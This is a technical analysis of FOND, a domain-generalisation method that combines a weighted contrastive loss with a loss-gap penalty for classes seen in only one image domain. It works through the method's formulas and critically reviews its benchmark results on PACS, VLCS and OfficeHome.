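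A developer could instead train the generator only on classes that occur in both styles, then apply it to horses. The generator would itself have to generalise to a new class, so the developer should check that the results still look like horses. Generated sketches may also contain artefacts. If the only generated sketches in the training set were of horses, the classifier could learn to recognise the artefacts instead of the animal. Including generated sketches of dogs as well would make the artefacts a less reliable sign of a horse.

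## How FOND uses shared classes: a weighted contrastive loss and a loss-gap penalty

FOND does not generate the missing pictures. It keeps the ordinary classification loss and adds two terms, both meant to make what the network learns from domain-shared classes useful for domain-linked ones. One term is a contrastive loss, which compares images in pairs. The other penalises any difference between the training losses on linked and shared classes. In the notation of Kaai, the objective is

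L_FOND = L_task + λ_xdom · L_xdom + λ_disc · L_disc

Here L_task is the cross-entropy on all images in a batch, L_xdom is the contrastive loss and L_disc is the loss-gap penalty. Each λ is a positive number that sets the strength of one added term. In the 2023 preprint, the objective is the same but the penalty is written L_fair. Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla returned to the problem in a 2025 journal article, *Bringing Equity to Classification*.

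Kaai motivates the contrastive term with a trade-off between two kinds of information:

max I(Z, Y) − λ I(Z, A)

Z stands for the features, Y for the class and A for domain-specific variation such as image style. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The classification loss raises the first term, and Kaai introduces the contrastive loss to lower the second. He concedes that no realistic network will keep all the information about the class and discard everything about the domain. With linked classes, the limit that Akuzawa and colleagues derived makes doing both impossible even in principle.

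### The network and one training step

FOND's network has a projection network, Q, in addition to the feature extractor F and the classifier head G. F is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It turns an image into a vector of 512 features, h, and Q turns h into a vector of 256 numbers, z. The network scales both vectors to length 1. Q and G each have two layers with a simple non-linear function between them.

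Each training step has six parts:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images from all the source domains.
2. Compute the features h of each image with F.
3. Compute z with Q, and calculate the contrastive loss from the pairs in the batch.
4. Compute one score per class from h with G, and calculate the cross-entropy.
5. Average the cross-entropy separately over images of linked classes and images of shared classes. The absolute difference between these two averages is the loss-gap penalty.
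6. Add the three terms and adjust the weights of F, G and Q to reduce the total.

After training, the developer keeps F and G and discards Q. Kaai cites earlier work to support separating the numbers used for the contrastive loss from those used for classification. The separation also weakens the method's influence on the classifier, because G uses h rather than z. Q could remove style information so that z is the same for photographs and sketches, while h still contains that information and G still uses it.

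The contrastive loss is a sum over the images in the batch, while the classification loss is an average. If an implementation follows the formulas literally, doubling the batch size roughly doubles the contrastive term relative to the other two, so a λ_xdom that suits one batch size may be too strong for a larger one.

### The supervised contrastive loss

FOND's contrastive term starts from the supervised contrastive loss that Khosla and colleagues published in 2020. The loss considers each image in turn as the anchor. Other images of the same class are its positives, and images of other classes are its negatives. For anchor i, the unweighted loss is

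ℓᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

P(i) is the set of positives in the batch, and |P(i)| is its size. The index p runs over the positives, and j runs over every image except the anchor. The product zᵢ·zⱼ is the cosine similarity of images i and j, which is 1 if their projections point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

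The fraction inside the logarithm is the positive's softmax share, which is its exponentiated similarity divided by the total for every image except the anchor. Suppose a batch contains an anchor, one positive and two negatives. The positive has a similarity of 0.6 and each negative 0.5, with τ = 0.1. The exponentials are e⁶ = 403.4 for the positive and e⁵ = 148.4 for each negative, so the shares are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The loss is −log 0.576 = 0.55. Training reduces the loss by raising the positive's similarity and lowering the negatives'.

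When an anchor has several positives, the loss already pulls hardest on the ones least similar to it. For example, a dog photograph might have similarity 0.8 to another dog photograph, 0.5 to a dog sketch and 0.5 to a negative. The other photograph then has 91% of the softmax total and the sketch 4.5%. The loss is lowest when the two positives have equal shares, so the gradient pulls the sketch towards the anchor and pushes the other photograph away almost as strongly. The plain loss therefore encourages features that match across domains for a shared class, even without extra weight, whereas a linked class has positives from only one domain, so the loss can only even out differences within that domain.

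Training can also even out the differences within a class too much. In *Improving Transfer and Robustness in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) argue that features must keep the right amount of spread to transfer well, and they modified the loss to maintain it. Kaai's formula has no term for this. If training draws all horse photographs to nearly the same point, it may discard differences among horses that would have helped with an unfamiliar style.

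### The pairs that a linked class lacks

FOND's version of the loss distinguishes four kinds of pair and gives extra weight to two of them:

L_xdom = Σᵢ −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ α(i,p) exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ β(i,j) exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

The weight α(i,p) equals a if the anchor and the positive come from different domains, and 1 otherwise. The weight β(i,j) equals b if the two images come from the same domain but belong to different classes, and 1 otherwise. Both a and b are at least 1.

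For the dog-and-horse training set, which has photographs and sketches of dogs but only photographs of horses, the available pairs are:

| Anchor | Same class, same domain | Same class, other domain (a) | Different class, same domain (b) | Different class, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | dog photographs | dog sketches | horse photographs | none |
| Dog sketch | dog sketches | dog photographs | none | horse photographs |
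| Horse photograph | horse photographs | none | dog photographs | dog sketches |

A horse photograph has no positives from another domain, so the weight a never applies to it, and the same is true of every linked class. The weight b does apply if other classes occur in the same domain. In the X-ray dataset whose positive and negative images came from separate repositories, neither weight would apply, because there are no same-class pairs across repositories and no different-class pairs within one.

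Kaai and colleagues give a hypothesis for each weight. Comparing the same class across domains should teach the network which features stay the same. In their example of coloured shapes, where each colour is a domain, these features include edges but not colour. Comparing different classes within one domain should help break the association between domain and class, because the network cannot use colour to separate a red circle from a red triangle. They also note that other work has had success with hard negatives, which are images that resemble the anchor but belong to another class. Negatives from the same domain are likely to be hard.

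Ma, Chen and colleagues report measurements that support that last assumption in *Letting Go of Self-Domain Awareness* (2023). They trained an ordinary classifier on PACS and measured its responses to various pictures, setting its response to one horse photograph at 100. Photographs of dogs, elephants and guitars scored between 75 and 92, while pictures in other styles, including those of horses, scored no more than 54. By this measure, a photograph of a guitar was more similar to the horse photograph than a sketch of a horse was.

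The pairs in the table do not force the network to learn anything about horse sketches. The contrastive loss on this training set reaches its minimum when all dogs map to one point and all horses map to another. A network can achieve this by mapping every sketch to the dog point, which is the shortcut the loss was meant to prevent. The loss does not penalise this shortcut because there are no same-domain negatives among the sketches.

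Adding elephants and guitars in both styles would change this. To tell dog, elephant and guitar sketches apart, the network would need to extract shape from them. It could still mistake a horse sketch for a dog or an elephant, but it would be more likely to have learned the features needed to recognise the horse. This is consistent with *Are all classes created equal?* (Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla, 2023), which limits its claims for FOND to training data with enough domain-shared classes.

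In a small batch, an image of a linked class can have no positives, because they can only come from its own domain. Kaai tests FOND in a Low setting, where about a third of the classes are shared, and a High setting, where about two thirds or more are. In the High setting on OfficeHome, 50 classes appear in two source domains each and 15 appear in one, so 115 class–domain pairs have images. If each image in a batch of 96 is equally likely to come from any of these pairs, an image of a linked class has a 44% chance of having no positive in the batch, compared with 19% for an image of a shared class. The formula divides by the number of positives, so an implementation has to skip images that have none or build batches in which every image has at least one.

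### What the weight b changes

In the example with one positive and two negatives, suppose one negative comes from the anchor's own domain and the other from a different domain. Setting b = 3 triples the same-domain negative's contribution to the denominator. The pull or push in the table is the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to each similarity.

| Pair | Similarity | Share, b = 1 | Share, b = 3 | Effect, b = 1 | Effect, b = 3 |
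|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.576 | 0.405 | pull of 4.24 | pull of 5.95 |
| Same-domain negative | 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.447 | push of 2.12 | push of 4.47 |
| Other-domain negative | 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.149 | push of 2.12 | push of 1.49 |

The weight more than doubles the push on the same-domain negative and reduces the push on the other negative by 30%. It also strengthens the pull on the positive, because the positive's share is now further from 1. Multiplying an exponential by b is the same as adding τ log b, here 0.11, to the similarity. The loss therefore behaves as if the same-domain negative had a similarity of 0.61, higher than the positive's.

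For a horse photograph, this shifts the emphasis from dog sketches to dog photographs. Style alone can separate the horse photograph from the sketches but not from the dog photographs, so the shift makes style less useful. But with b = 3, a quarter of the total push still comes from the other-domain negative, and the network can achieve that part of the separation by detecting sketches. The other-domain share approaches zero only as b grows without limit.

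A cue that separates horse photographs from dog photographs, such as coat texture, may be missing from sketches. The weight b does not encourage the model to use the outline instead. That encouragement can come only from the shared classes, whose photographs and sketches must match, and it helps with horses only if the invariance carries over to them.

### Why the weight a has no effect in the printed formula

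The weight on same-class pairs from different domains is the part of the loss that refers most directly to invariance. In the formula, however, it appears only in the numerator inside the logarithm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for one cross-domain positive

−log [ a · exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / D ] = −log a − zᵢ·zₚ/τ + log D

where D is the denominator, which does not contain a. The term −log a is a constant. Changing the network's weights does not change it, so its gradient is zero.

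The same is true of the whole loss. If three quarters of an anchor's positives come from other domains, the extra term for that anchor is −¾ log a. This term varies with the mix of images in each batch but does not depend on the features, so training with a = 2 or a = 10 produces the same updates as training with a = 1, if everything else is equal. Neither the preprint nor the thesis mentions this. Both describe a as increasing the weight of the similarity between same-class images from different domains.

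The weight would have an effect elsewhere in the formula, but not always the intended one. The following table uses the earlier example with b = 1 and a positive from another domain.

| Position of a = 2 | Pull on the cross-domain positive |
|---|---|
| Absent | 4.24 |
| Numerator only, as printed | 4.24 |
| Numerator and denominator | 2.69 |
| In front of the logarithm | 8.48 |

Putting *a* in both the numerator and the denominator would raise the positive's share from 0.576 to 0.731. This would lower the loss without any change to the network, and the pull would weaken. The simplest way to strengthen the pull on these pairs is to multiply the logarithm by *a*.

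The result affects how to interpret the comparison between FOND and its variants. In the variants' names, the backslash means "without", and F, B and A stand for the fairness penalty, the weight b and the weight a.

| Variant | Contrastive loss | Weight a | Weight b | Loss-gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOND\FBA | yes | 1 | 1 | no |
| FOND\FB | yes | 1 or more | 1 | no |
| FOND\F | yes | 1 or more | 1 or more | no |
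| FOND | yes | 1 or more | 1 or more | yes |

If the code matches the formula, FOND\FBA and FOND\FB should be the same method, but the thesis reports different accuracies for them, with a gap of seven percentage points in one case. The difference may be due to chance, because each variant had its own random search for settings such as the learning rate. Or the code may put *a* in a different place from the formula. The derivation covers only the printed formula, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

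### The loss-gap penalty as a changing weight

Kaai introduces the penalty as a counterweight to the contrastive loss. Pairs from different domains exist only for shared classes, so emphasising them favours those classes. The penalty is meant to require that what the network learns from shared classes also helps with linked ones. Its formula is

L_disc = | L_L − L_S |

where L_L and L_S are the average cross-entropies on linked and shared classes. It contains no comparison between features and no domain labels, apart from the division of classes into linked and shared. What it does is change how much each group counts in the classification loss.

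Let p be the share of linked-class images in the batch. The classification loss is then p L_L + (1 − p) L_S. Adding λ times the penalty gives

- (p + λ) L_L + (1 − p − λ) L_S if the linked loss is higher,
- (p − λ) L_L + (1 − p + λ) L_S if the linked loss is lower.

With p = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the weights on linked and shared classes are 0.8 and 0.2 in the first case, and −0.2 and 1.2 in the second. The penalty moves weight from one group to the other, and the total is always 1.

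A negative weight means the objective gets worse when the network improves on linked classes. Suppose the shared loss is 0.50 and the linked loss falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The classification loss drops by 0.03, but the penalty term rises by 0.05, so the total increases by 0.02. The gradient from these two terms then pushes the linked loss up, unless the shared loss also falls. This happens whenever the linked loss is lower than the shared loss and λ is larger than p.

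The penalty could hold back the linked classes it was meant to help, because these classes can be easy to fit. All their training images come from one domain, so they vary less, and the domain itself may help to identify them. Holding them back may not hurt performance on a new domain, since it could discourage a very confident fit to one style, but this is hardly the effect the paper describes.

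The penalty also has a different effect in the Low and High settings. VLCS has two shared and three linked classes in the Low setting, and four shared and one linked in the High setting. Each shared class appears in two source domains. If every class–domain pair supplied the same number of images, a penalty weight of 0.5 would have these effects whenever the linked loss was higher:

| Setting | Linked weight without penalty | Linked weight with penalty | Shared weight without penalty | Shared weight with penalty |
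|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| High | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

In the High setting, the penalty multiplies the weight of the linked class by 5.5 and leaves the shared classes with a substantial role. In the Low setting, it only about doubles the linked weight and almost removes the shared classes from the classification loss. The network can learn how objects change between domains only from the shared classes, so in this setting the penalty would undermine the transfer it is meant to support.

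Kaai finds that the penalty is useful in the High setting but not in the Low one, and attributes this to fairness being harder to impose with less shared data. The weights suggest a more specific reason, although 0.5 is only an example and the best value may have been smaller in the Low setting.

### Equal training losses, unequal accuracy

Kaai and colleagues considered applying the usual fairness criteria to linked and shared classes but decided against it. These criteria compare groups of people, such as men and women. Demographic parity requires a model to give each outcome equally often in every group, and equalised odds requires the same rates of true and false positives in each group. Membership in the linked set would have taken the place of gender. They rejected this because a prediction in this setting depends completely on the group. Whenever the model correctly answers "horse",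 for example, it also identifies the image as belonging to a linked class.

Criteria that hold the class fixed are no better, because all horses belong to the linked group, which leaves no second group to compare. FOND therefore equalises error rates, using the classification loss to measure them.

But they can only measure the loss on source domains, which guarantees little, as the dog-and-horse set shows. If 10% of horses and 10% of dogs have a misleading outline, as in the original calculation, the Bayes-optimal classifier has an average cross-entropy of 0.33 on horses and 0.16 on dogs. The loss on dogs is lower because every sketch is a dog, which makes sketches easy to classify.

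With λ = 0.5, the best classifier makes the two losses equal, at about 0.23. Its predictions are those it would make if horses were nearly twice as common among the photographs as they are, so its probability of "horse" for a horse-shaped photograph rises from 90% to 94%. For a sketch, that probability stays at zero, because the penalty can only reweight images in the training data, which has no horse sketches. Even with no loss gap, the classifier would recognise all the dogs in new sketches but none of the horses.

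Equal losses do not guarantee equal accuracy, even on the training data. This classifier labels 90% of the horses and 95% of the dogs correctly.

Fairness methods in general have the same limitation. *Fair Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that they usually ignore changes of domain, so the fairness they achieve in training may not hold in an unseen domain. It proposes bounds on both error and unfairness in the target domain, whereas FOND's penalty has no such bound.

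In a real network, the penalty can still affect performance in a new domain indirectly. Raising the weight of linked classes makes the extractor keep more of the features that identify them. The classifier may also predict these classes more often in every domain, which would raise their recall in the target domain but lower their precision.

### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training addresses a similar problem without a penalty. The version that Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks in 2020, group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. For linked and shared classes, this objective would be

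max(L_L, L_S) = ½ (L_L + L_S) + ½ | L_L − L_S |

The right-hand side is the average of the two losses plus a gap penalty with a weight of one half. FOND's classification loss and penalty are identical to group-robust training only when the batch contains equal numbers of linked and shared images and λ_disc is 0.5. Group-robust training gives the worse group a weight of 1 and the better group a weight of 0. Because neither weight is negative, it never worsens one group merely to close the gap.

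On the dog-and-horse set, both approaches lead to the same classifier, which gives every sketch zero probability of being a horse. Treating each combination of class and domain as its own group would not help, because the "horse sketches" group would be empty and have no loss to minimise. According to *Semantic-Aware Co-Parallel Network for Cross-Scene Hyperspectral Image Classification*, Sagawa and colleagues greatly improved accuracy on the worst group. Their approach can do this for a rare combination, such as waterbirds on land, because the training set contains some examples of it.

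Even with examples in every group, minimising the worst-case loss may not be enough. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) recounts an earlier finding that distributionally robust optimisation by itself may not improve generalisation. One reason is that a large network can bring the training loss close to zero in every group, however much the groups' losses differ on new images. FOND's penalty would then also have almost no effect late in training, because the gap between two losses close to zero is also close to zero, and so are the gradients of both losses.

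V-REx, another domain generalisation method, penalises the variance of training losses across domains, whereas FOND penalises the absolute difference between two losses. The V-REx formula could also compare linked and shared classes. With two groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap, so a gap of 0.2 and a penalty weight of 0.5 would shift the group weights by 0.05, and the shift would shrink as the gap closed. FOND's penalty, at the same weight, shifts them by 0.5 whatever the size of the gap and reverses direction as soon as the other loss becomes higher. When the losses are nearly equal, the weights can therefore alternate from one batch to the next.

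### Other ways of choosing and weighting pairs

SelfReg, one of the methods that Kaai compares with FOND, also uses a contrastive objective. According to Kaai, it interpolates linearly between the features of random cross-domain pairs and applies the objective to the mixtures, which makes the feature space smoother. For a shared class, a mixture of a photograph and a sketch can represent an intermediate style that no real image has, but for a class found only in photographs, mixing two of its own images produces another point among the photographs. FOND chooses and weights real pairs instead of creating intermediate features.

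The method of Ma and colleagues, MsCtrl, is closer to FOND. It too gives extra weight to different-class pairs within a domain, for much the same reason. Each other-domain negative has a weight of 1, and each same-domain negative has a weight of

(η(2N − 2) − m₁) / m₂

where 2N is the number of images in the batch, m₁ is the number of other-domain negatives, m₂ is the number of same-domain negatives, and η is a setting of at least 1. In a batch of 128 images with 72 other-domain and 36 same-domain negatives, η = 1 gives a weight of 1.5. FOND's b is a fixed number, while this weight depends on the composition of the batch.

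Ma and colleagues tested different strengths on PACS, with all classes present in every source domain and the rest of the method unchanged. The first column gives the average weight of same-domain negatives relative to other-domain negatives.

| Relative weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 85.20% |
| 1.7 | 86.40% |
| 6.3 | 86.30% |
| 20.3 | 85.98% |
| 43.7 | 85.97% |

The extra weight improved results by about one point, and very large weights helped less. Ma and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the limited variety of negatives within a single domain. A linked class may reach this limit sooner, because its only domain also lacks some of the other classes. The one-point gain is only about as large as the variation between runs on some of the hidden domains.

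The choice of positives mattered more. Accuracy was 82.93% with positives from any domain, 83.43% with positives from only the anchor's own domain, and 86.40% with positives from only other domains. In the last case, training reduced the average distance between positives by a factor of more than 27, compared with a reduction of only about 3% when positives could come from any domain. These results support the idea behind FOND's weight a, at least for classes that occur in every domain.

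These results are less encouraging for linked classes, which lack the cross-domain pairs responsible for the gain. MsCtrl builds its batches by matching each anchor with an image of the same class from another domain. If horses appear only in photographs, a horse image has no such match, so this rule would exclude it from the contrastive loss, even as a negative for other images. FOND also accepts positives from the same domain, which keeps linked classes in the loss, although their positives provide no direct information about other styles.

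More recently, Son, Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *FixCLR*, adapt contrastive learning to domain generalisation with only a few labelled images. They argue that earlier methods for this setting did not explicitly train features to be invariant across all domains. Their loss is based on negative pairs, meaning images of different classes, which linked classes do have. It is therefore defined for a linked class even though that class has no second domain. But FixCLR addresses a shortage of labels rather than missing class–domain pairs. Pushing horse photographs away from dog sketches and dog photographs still doesn't determine where the network will place its first sketch of a horse.

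## What the FOND experiments show

When most classes in the training set were shared, FOND averaged 43.9% accuracy on linked classes, compared with 34.6% for ordinary training. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from one class in one benchmark. When only about 40% of classes were shared, FOND did no better than ordinary training on linked classes.

### Ten baselines and two mixtures of classes

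Kaai compared FOND and its three reduced variants with ten other methods. Seven were already in the 2023 preprint: ERM, CORAL, MLDG, SelfReg, ARM (meta-learning), CAD (contrastive) and Transfer (adversarial training combined with meta-learning). The thesis added PGrad, CausIRL (which draws on causal models) and EQRM (which minimises a quantile of the risk across domains instead of the average).

Every method started from the same ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. Kaai replaced its final layer, added dropout, froze the batch-normalisation layers and fine-tuned the rest. All methods used the same image augmentation, which included random cropping, colour jitter and conversion to greyscale, so even ERM had some help in ignoring colour.

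Kaai chose the linked and shared classes at random and put each shared class in only two of the three source domains.

| Benchmark | Shared and linked classes, Low | Shared and linked classes, High | Source pairs with images, Low | Source pairs with images, High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 3 and 4 | 5 and 2 | 10 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| VLCS | 2 and 3 | 4 and 1 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| OfficeHome | 25 and 40 | 50 and 15 | 90 of 195 | 115 of 195 |

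The High setting has more shared classes than the Low one, but it also has more training images, because each class that becomes shared gains a second domain. If every class-domain pair has the same number of images, the linked classes also fall from 40–44% of the training data to 11–17%.

For each benchmark and setting, every method was trained with each of the four domains held out in turn, using five random draws of hyperparameters, and the whole procedure was run three times. This search was much smaller than DomainBed's, which draws 20 sets of hyperparameters, but it still took 360 runs per method and 5,040 in all.

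### Accuracy on linked classes

The figures below are the percentages of linked-class images from the held-out domains that each method classified correctly, averaged over classes, with standard errors. "Best baseline" is the highest score among the ten baselines in each row.

| Setting | Benchmark | ERM | Best baseline | FOND without the penalty | FOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | VLCS | 51.8 ± 3.3 | 51.8 ± 3.3 (ERM) | 51.7 ± 6.0 | 72.1 ± 3.5 |
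| High | PACS | 14.7 ± 2.2 | 17.9 ± 2.0 (EQRM) | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 19.1 ± 0.6 |
| High | OfficeHome | 37.5 ± 0.6 | 39.5 ± 0.6 (SelfReg) | 40.8 ± 0.6 | 40.6 ± 0.4 |
| High | Average | 34.6 | 34.6 (ERM) | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Low | VLCS | 50.7 ± 1.0 | 50.8 ± 2.0 (MLDG) | 48.5 ± 1.0 | 48.0 ± 0.4 |
| Low | PACS | 36.5 ± 0.5 | 38.0 ± 0.1 (MLDG) | 35.3 ± 0.5 | 35.3 ± 1.2 |
| Low | OfficeHome | 38.5 ± 0.4 | 40.9 ± 0.2 (CausIRL) | 40.6 ± 0.6 | 40.3 ± 0.3 |
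| Low | Average | 41.9 | 42.3 (MLDG) | 41.5 | 41.2 |

In the High setting, FOND beat all ten baselines on every benchmark. Its lead over the best baseline was 20.3 points on VLCS, 1.2 on PACS and 1.1 on OfficeHome. The PACS and OfficeHome leads are at most about 1.5 times their standard errors. Compared with ERM, FOND gained 3.1 points on OfficeHome, which is large relative to the standard error. Its 4.4-point gain on PACS is just under two standard errors, which is weak evidence with three repeats.

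In the Low setting, FOND was slightly worse than ERM on average, though better on OfficeHome. Kaai and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only when there are enough shared classes. With only two settings, the experiments cannot show how many are enough, or whether the number of shared classes matters more than their proportion. OfficeHome has 25 shared classes in its Low setting, five times as many as PACS has in its High setting.

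Every method does much worse on linked classes than on shared ones, which is the gap that motivated the work. In Kaai's plot of averages over the benchmarks, the methods score roughly 56% to 64% on shared classes and 34% to 44% on linked ones. Part of this gap may arise because the two groups contain different classes, some of which may be harder to recognise in any domain.

### One class supplies most of the gain

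In the High setting, FOND beats ERM by an average of 9.3 points, of which VLCS contributes 6.8, PACS 1.5 and OfficeHome 1.0. VLCS has only one linked class in this setting, so its 6.8 points depend on how well the network recognises that class. The preprint lists it as class 1, which would be "car" if the classes are numbered alphabetically from zero.

The standard errors measure how much the result varies when the search and training are repeated. They do not cover the choice of linked classes, because the preprint's printed list suggests that all three repeats used the same ones. With "bird" or "chair" as the linked class, the gain might have been much smaller, or larger. Averaging over four held-out domains helps with differences between domains but does not address the choice of linked classes.

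A classifier can also easily raise its accuracy on one class by getting more of the others wrong. One that labelled every VLCS picture "car" would score 100% on this measure. On PACS, which has two linked classes, a classifier that always predicted the same one of them would score 50%, more than twice FOND's result. FOND clearly does not do this, but neither the preprint nor the thesis reports precision, which would show how much it over-predicts the linked classes.

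On VLCS, FOND's strong result seems to come with lower accuracy on the shared classes, as Kaai and colleagues observe. Both works show this drop only in plots. The preprint refers readers to its main table for the exact values, but that table lists only linked classes.

With one linked class and four shared ones, a gain of 20.3 points on the linked class leaves the five-class average unchanged if the shared classes lose about 5.1 points each. The thesis calls FOND's performance on shared classes competitive, and the preprint describes it as more competitive on benchmarks with more classes. By that account, the loss on shared classes was greatest on VLCS, where most of the gain came from.

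Kaai suggests dropping the penalty to reconcile the two groups. On VLCS in the High setting, this would lose the entire gain over ERM, because FOND scored 51.7% without the penalty and ERM scored 51.8%.

### Hyperparameters chosen on the test domains

The selection procedure makes all these figures look better than a developer should expect. As Kaai describes it, each run sets aside 20% of the source images to decide which version of the network to keep. The procedure then scores each of the five hyperparameter sets by its linked-class accuracy on the held-out domains, averaged over all four, and reports the accuracy of the highest-scoring set on those same domains.

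Kaai writes that this avoids using out-of-distribution data to choose a model. But the held-out domains are the test domains, so the procedure does use such data to choose the hyperparameters. The number of runs supports this reading, because three benchmarks, two settings, four held-out domains, five draws and three repeats account for all 360, leaving none for cross-validation within the source domains. However, the preprint calls the procedure "training-domain validation", DomainBed's name for a rule that uses only source images. If the code follows that rule, this objection does not apply.

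The choice is understandable, because source images cannot be used to test whether the network would recognise a linked class in another domain. But a developer with no target data has the same problem and cannot solve it by looking at the test results.

Taking the best of five results inflates the score more when the results vary more. If they follow a normal distribution, the best is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. This adds 2.3 points for a method whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between draws, and 5.8 points if the standard deviation is 5.

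All the methods had five draws, but they may not have benefited equally. FOND has more settings to vary than ERM. One of them, the strength of the loss-gap penalty, can directly trade accuracy on shared classes for accuracy on linked ones. The score excludes shared classes, so the search does not penalise a setting for lowering accuracy on them.

The advantage is not automatic. In the Low results, FOND finished behind ERM on VLCS and PACS even though the search used the same rule. However, VLCS has less scope for the trade because it has three linked classes, and favouring one means assigning it pictures that belong to the other two.

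A comparison under DomainBed's source-only rule would give a more realistic estimate. Including ERM with extra weight on the linked classes, tuned in the same way, would be useful. Kaai chose ten baselines from methods that tolerate different class distributions across domains, but none is described as simply reweighting the classes.

### Why PACS accuracy falls from Low to High

On PACS, the High setting seems to greatly reduce accuracy on linked classes. ERM falls from 36.5% to 14.7% and FOND from 35.3% to 19.1%, although both now train on more shared classes and more images.

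Most of the fall comes from a change in which classes are averaged. Four classes are linked in the Low setting, but only two of them remain linked in the High setting. These are classes 1 and 6 in the preprint's list, or "elephant" and "person" if the numbering is alphabetical. The other two have become shared, so the average no longer includes them.

Kaai plotted the accuracy on the two remaining classes in both settings. The plot's vertical axis ends at 19.5%, just above the highest value, so no method exceeded about 19% accuracy on these classes, even in the Low setting. ERM's four-class average was 36.5%, so the other two linked classes must have averaged at least 54%. The High setting removed those easier classes from the average and left the two that every method already handled badly.

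FOND improved on these two classes between the Low and High settings. The plot's scale begins at 11%, so the improvement is at most about 8 points. The improvement fits the idea that more shared classes help linked classes, though the extra training images could also have contributed.

FOND still misclassifies four out of five pictures of its linked classes, which would make it unusable for them in practice. Guessing uniformly among the seven PACS classes would be right 14.3% of the time. ERM does about as well, at 14.7%, and six baselines scored between 12.6% and 13.8%. The networks have learned to recognise the shared classes and apparently put most elephants and people among those, so they are not guessing at random.

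### On OfficeHome, more shared classes made the same classes worse

OfficeHome has the most linked classes, so its averages depend least on any one of them. FOND's linked-class accuracy rises only slightly from Low to High, from 40.3% to 40.6%. But the two averages again cover different classes, and this time the change of classes shifts the comparison in the opposite direction.

When Kaai tracked only the classes linked in both settings, their accuracy fell with every algorithm, according to the preprint. The plot's scale extends to 54%, but no method exceeds 41.7% on these classes in the High setting, so at least one method must have lost about 12 points. The classes that stayed linked were evidently easier than the rest to begin with, and averaging only those classes hid the decline.

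Kaai's explanation is that 25 classes became shared on OfficeHome, compared with two on each of the other benchmarks, and that the algorithms prioritised this larger group. The preprint adds that OfficeHome has far fewer images per linked class. However, the linked classes' share of the training data shrinks by similar proportions on all three benchmarks, and FOND's accuracy on the tracked classes still rose on PACS and VLCS.

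Competition between classes may explain the difference. In the Low setting, most of OfficeHome's classes are linked, so in an unfamiliar style a linked class competes mainly with others that were also seen in only one style. In the High setting, 50 of the 64 other classes have appeared in two styles and have twice as many images. The network could extract better features for every class and still recognise fewer pictures of the linked ones, because the classes they compete with have become stronger.

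Kaai suggests an experiment for future work that would help test this. It would train on linked and shared classes together but limit the classifier's choices to the linked ones. If accuracy on OfficeHome's 15 linked classes then rose as more classes became shared, the features would have improved, and competition would be the likely cause of the fall. If accuracy still fell, the shared classes would not be improving the features.

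OfficeHome also gives the best results for methods that align domains. CORAL beat ERM on linked classes by 2.2 points in the Low setting and 1.4 in the High, and SelfReg and CausIRL gained 1.5 to 2.4 points. Kaai and colleagues found that CORAL and SelfReg also beat ERM on OfficeHome's shared classes. On VLCS and PACS, CORAL scored below ERM in both settings.

This is surprising given the proofs about alignment. If the shared classes are spread evenly, two source domains in the Low setting have only about eight of their 30 classes in common, so perfect alignment would force the error rates on the two domains to add up to at least 72%. But the strength of CORAL's penalty is tuned, and the tuned value could be small. CORAL also matches only covariances, so even a strong penalty need not make the feature distributions identical. Weak alignment that reduces some differences in style can evidently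 help a linked class by a couple of points.

### What each part of FOND contributes

Kaai's variants add the parts of FOND one at a time. All but the last column are for the High setting.

| Training objective | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Average, High | Average, Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 34.6 | 41.9 |
| Plain contrastive loss added | 51.3 | 17.3 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
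| Weight *a* added | 44.0 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 41.4 |
| Weight *b* added | 51.7 | 17.5 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 |
| Penalty added (full FOND) | 72.1 | 19.1 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 41.2 |

The VLCS result comes from the penalty, since no row above it in the table improves on ERM there. The penalty adds 1.6 points on PACS and subtracts 0.2 on OfficeHome, and it never helps in the Low setting.

Kaai attributes the contrast to the kind of domain shift. The VLCS domains are all collections of photographs, so terms that depend on telling domains apart have few differences to use, while the penalty does not compare domains. This may be true, but it does not explain why the model recognises more cars when trained with the penalty.

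The penalty changes how much each class counts in the classification loss, which would help most where the network already gives the correct class a moderate probability. Suppose it triples the odds that the classifier gives to a linked class. For a car from another photo collection, a probability of 30% would rise to 56%, making "car" the prediction. For an elephant sketch, a probability of 2% would rise only to 6%. On this account, the penalty changes borderline decisions on VLCS but can do little on PACS, where the correct class starts with a very low probability. This would also explain why the gain came with lower accuracy on shared classes.

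The experiments cannot confirm this, because no variant adds the penalty to ERM without the contrastive loss. If that simpler combination also reached about 72% on VLCS, the result would have little to do with learning invariant features.

Without the penalty, FOND beats the baselines by about two points on average in the High setting. Kaai and colleagues take the results of this version as support for the two pair weights, but the plain contrastive loss provides more than half of that gain. Together, the two weights add 0.8 points in the High setting and 0.5 in the Low setting.

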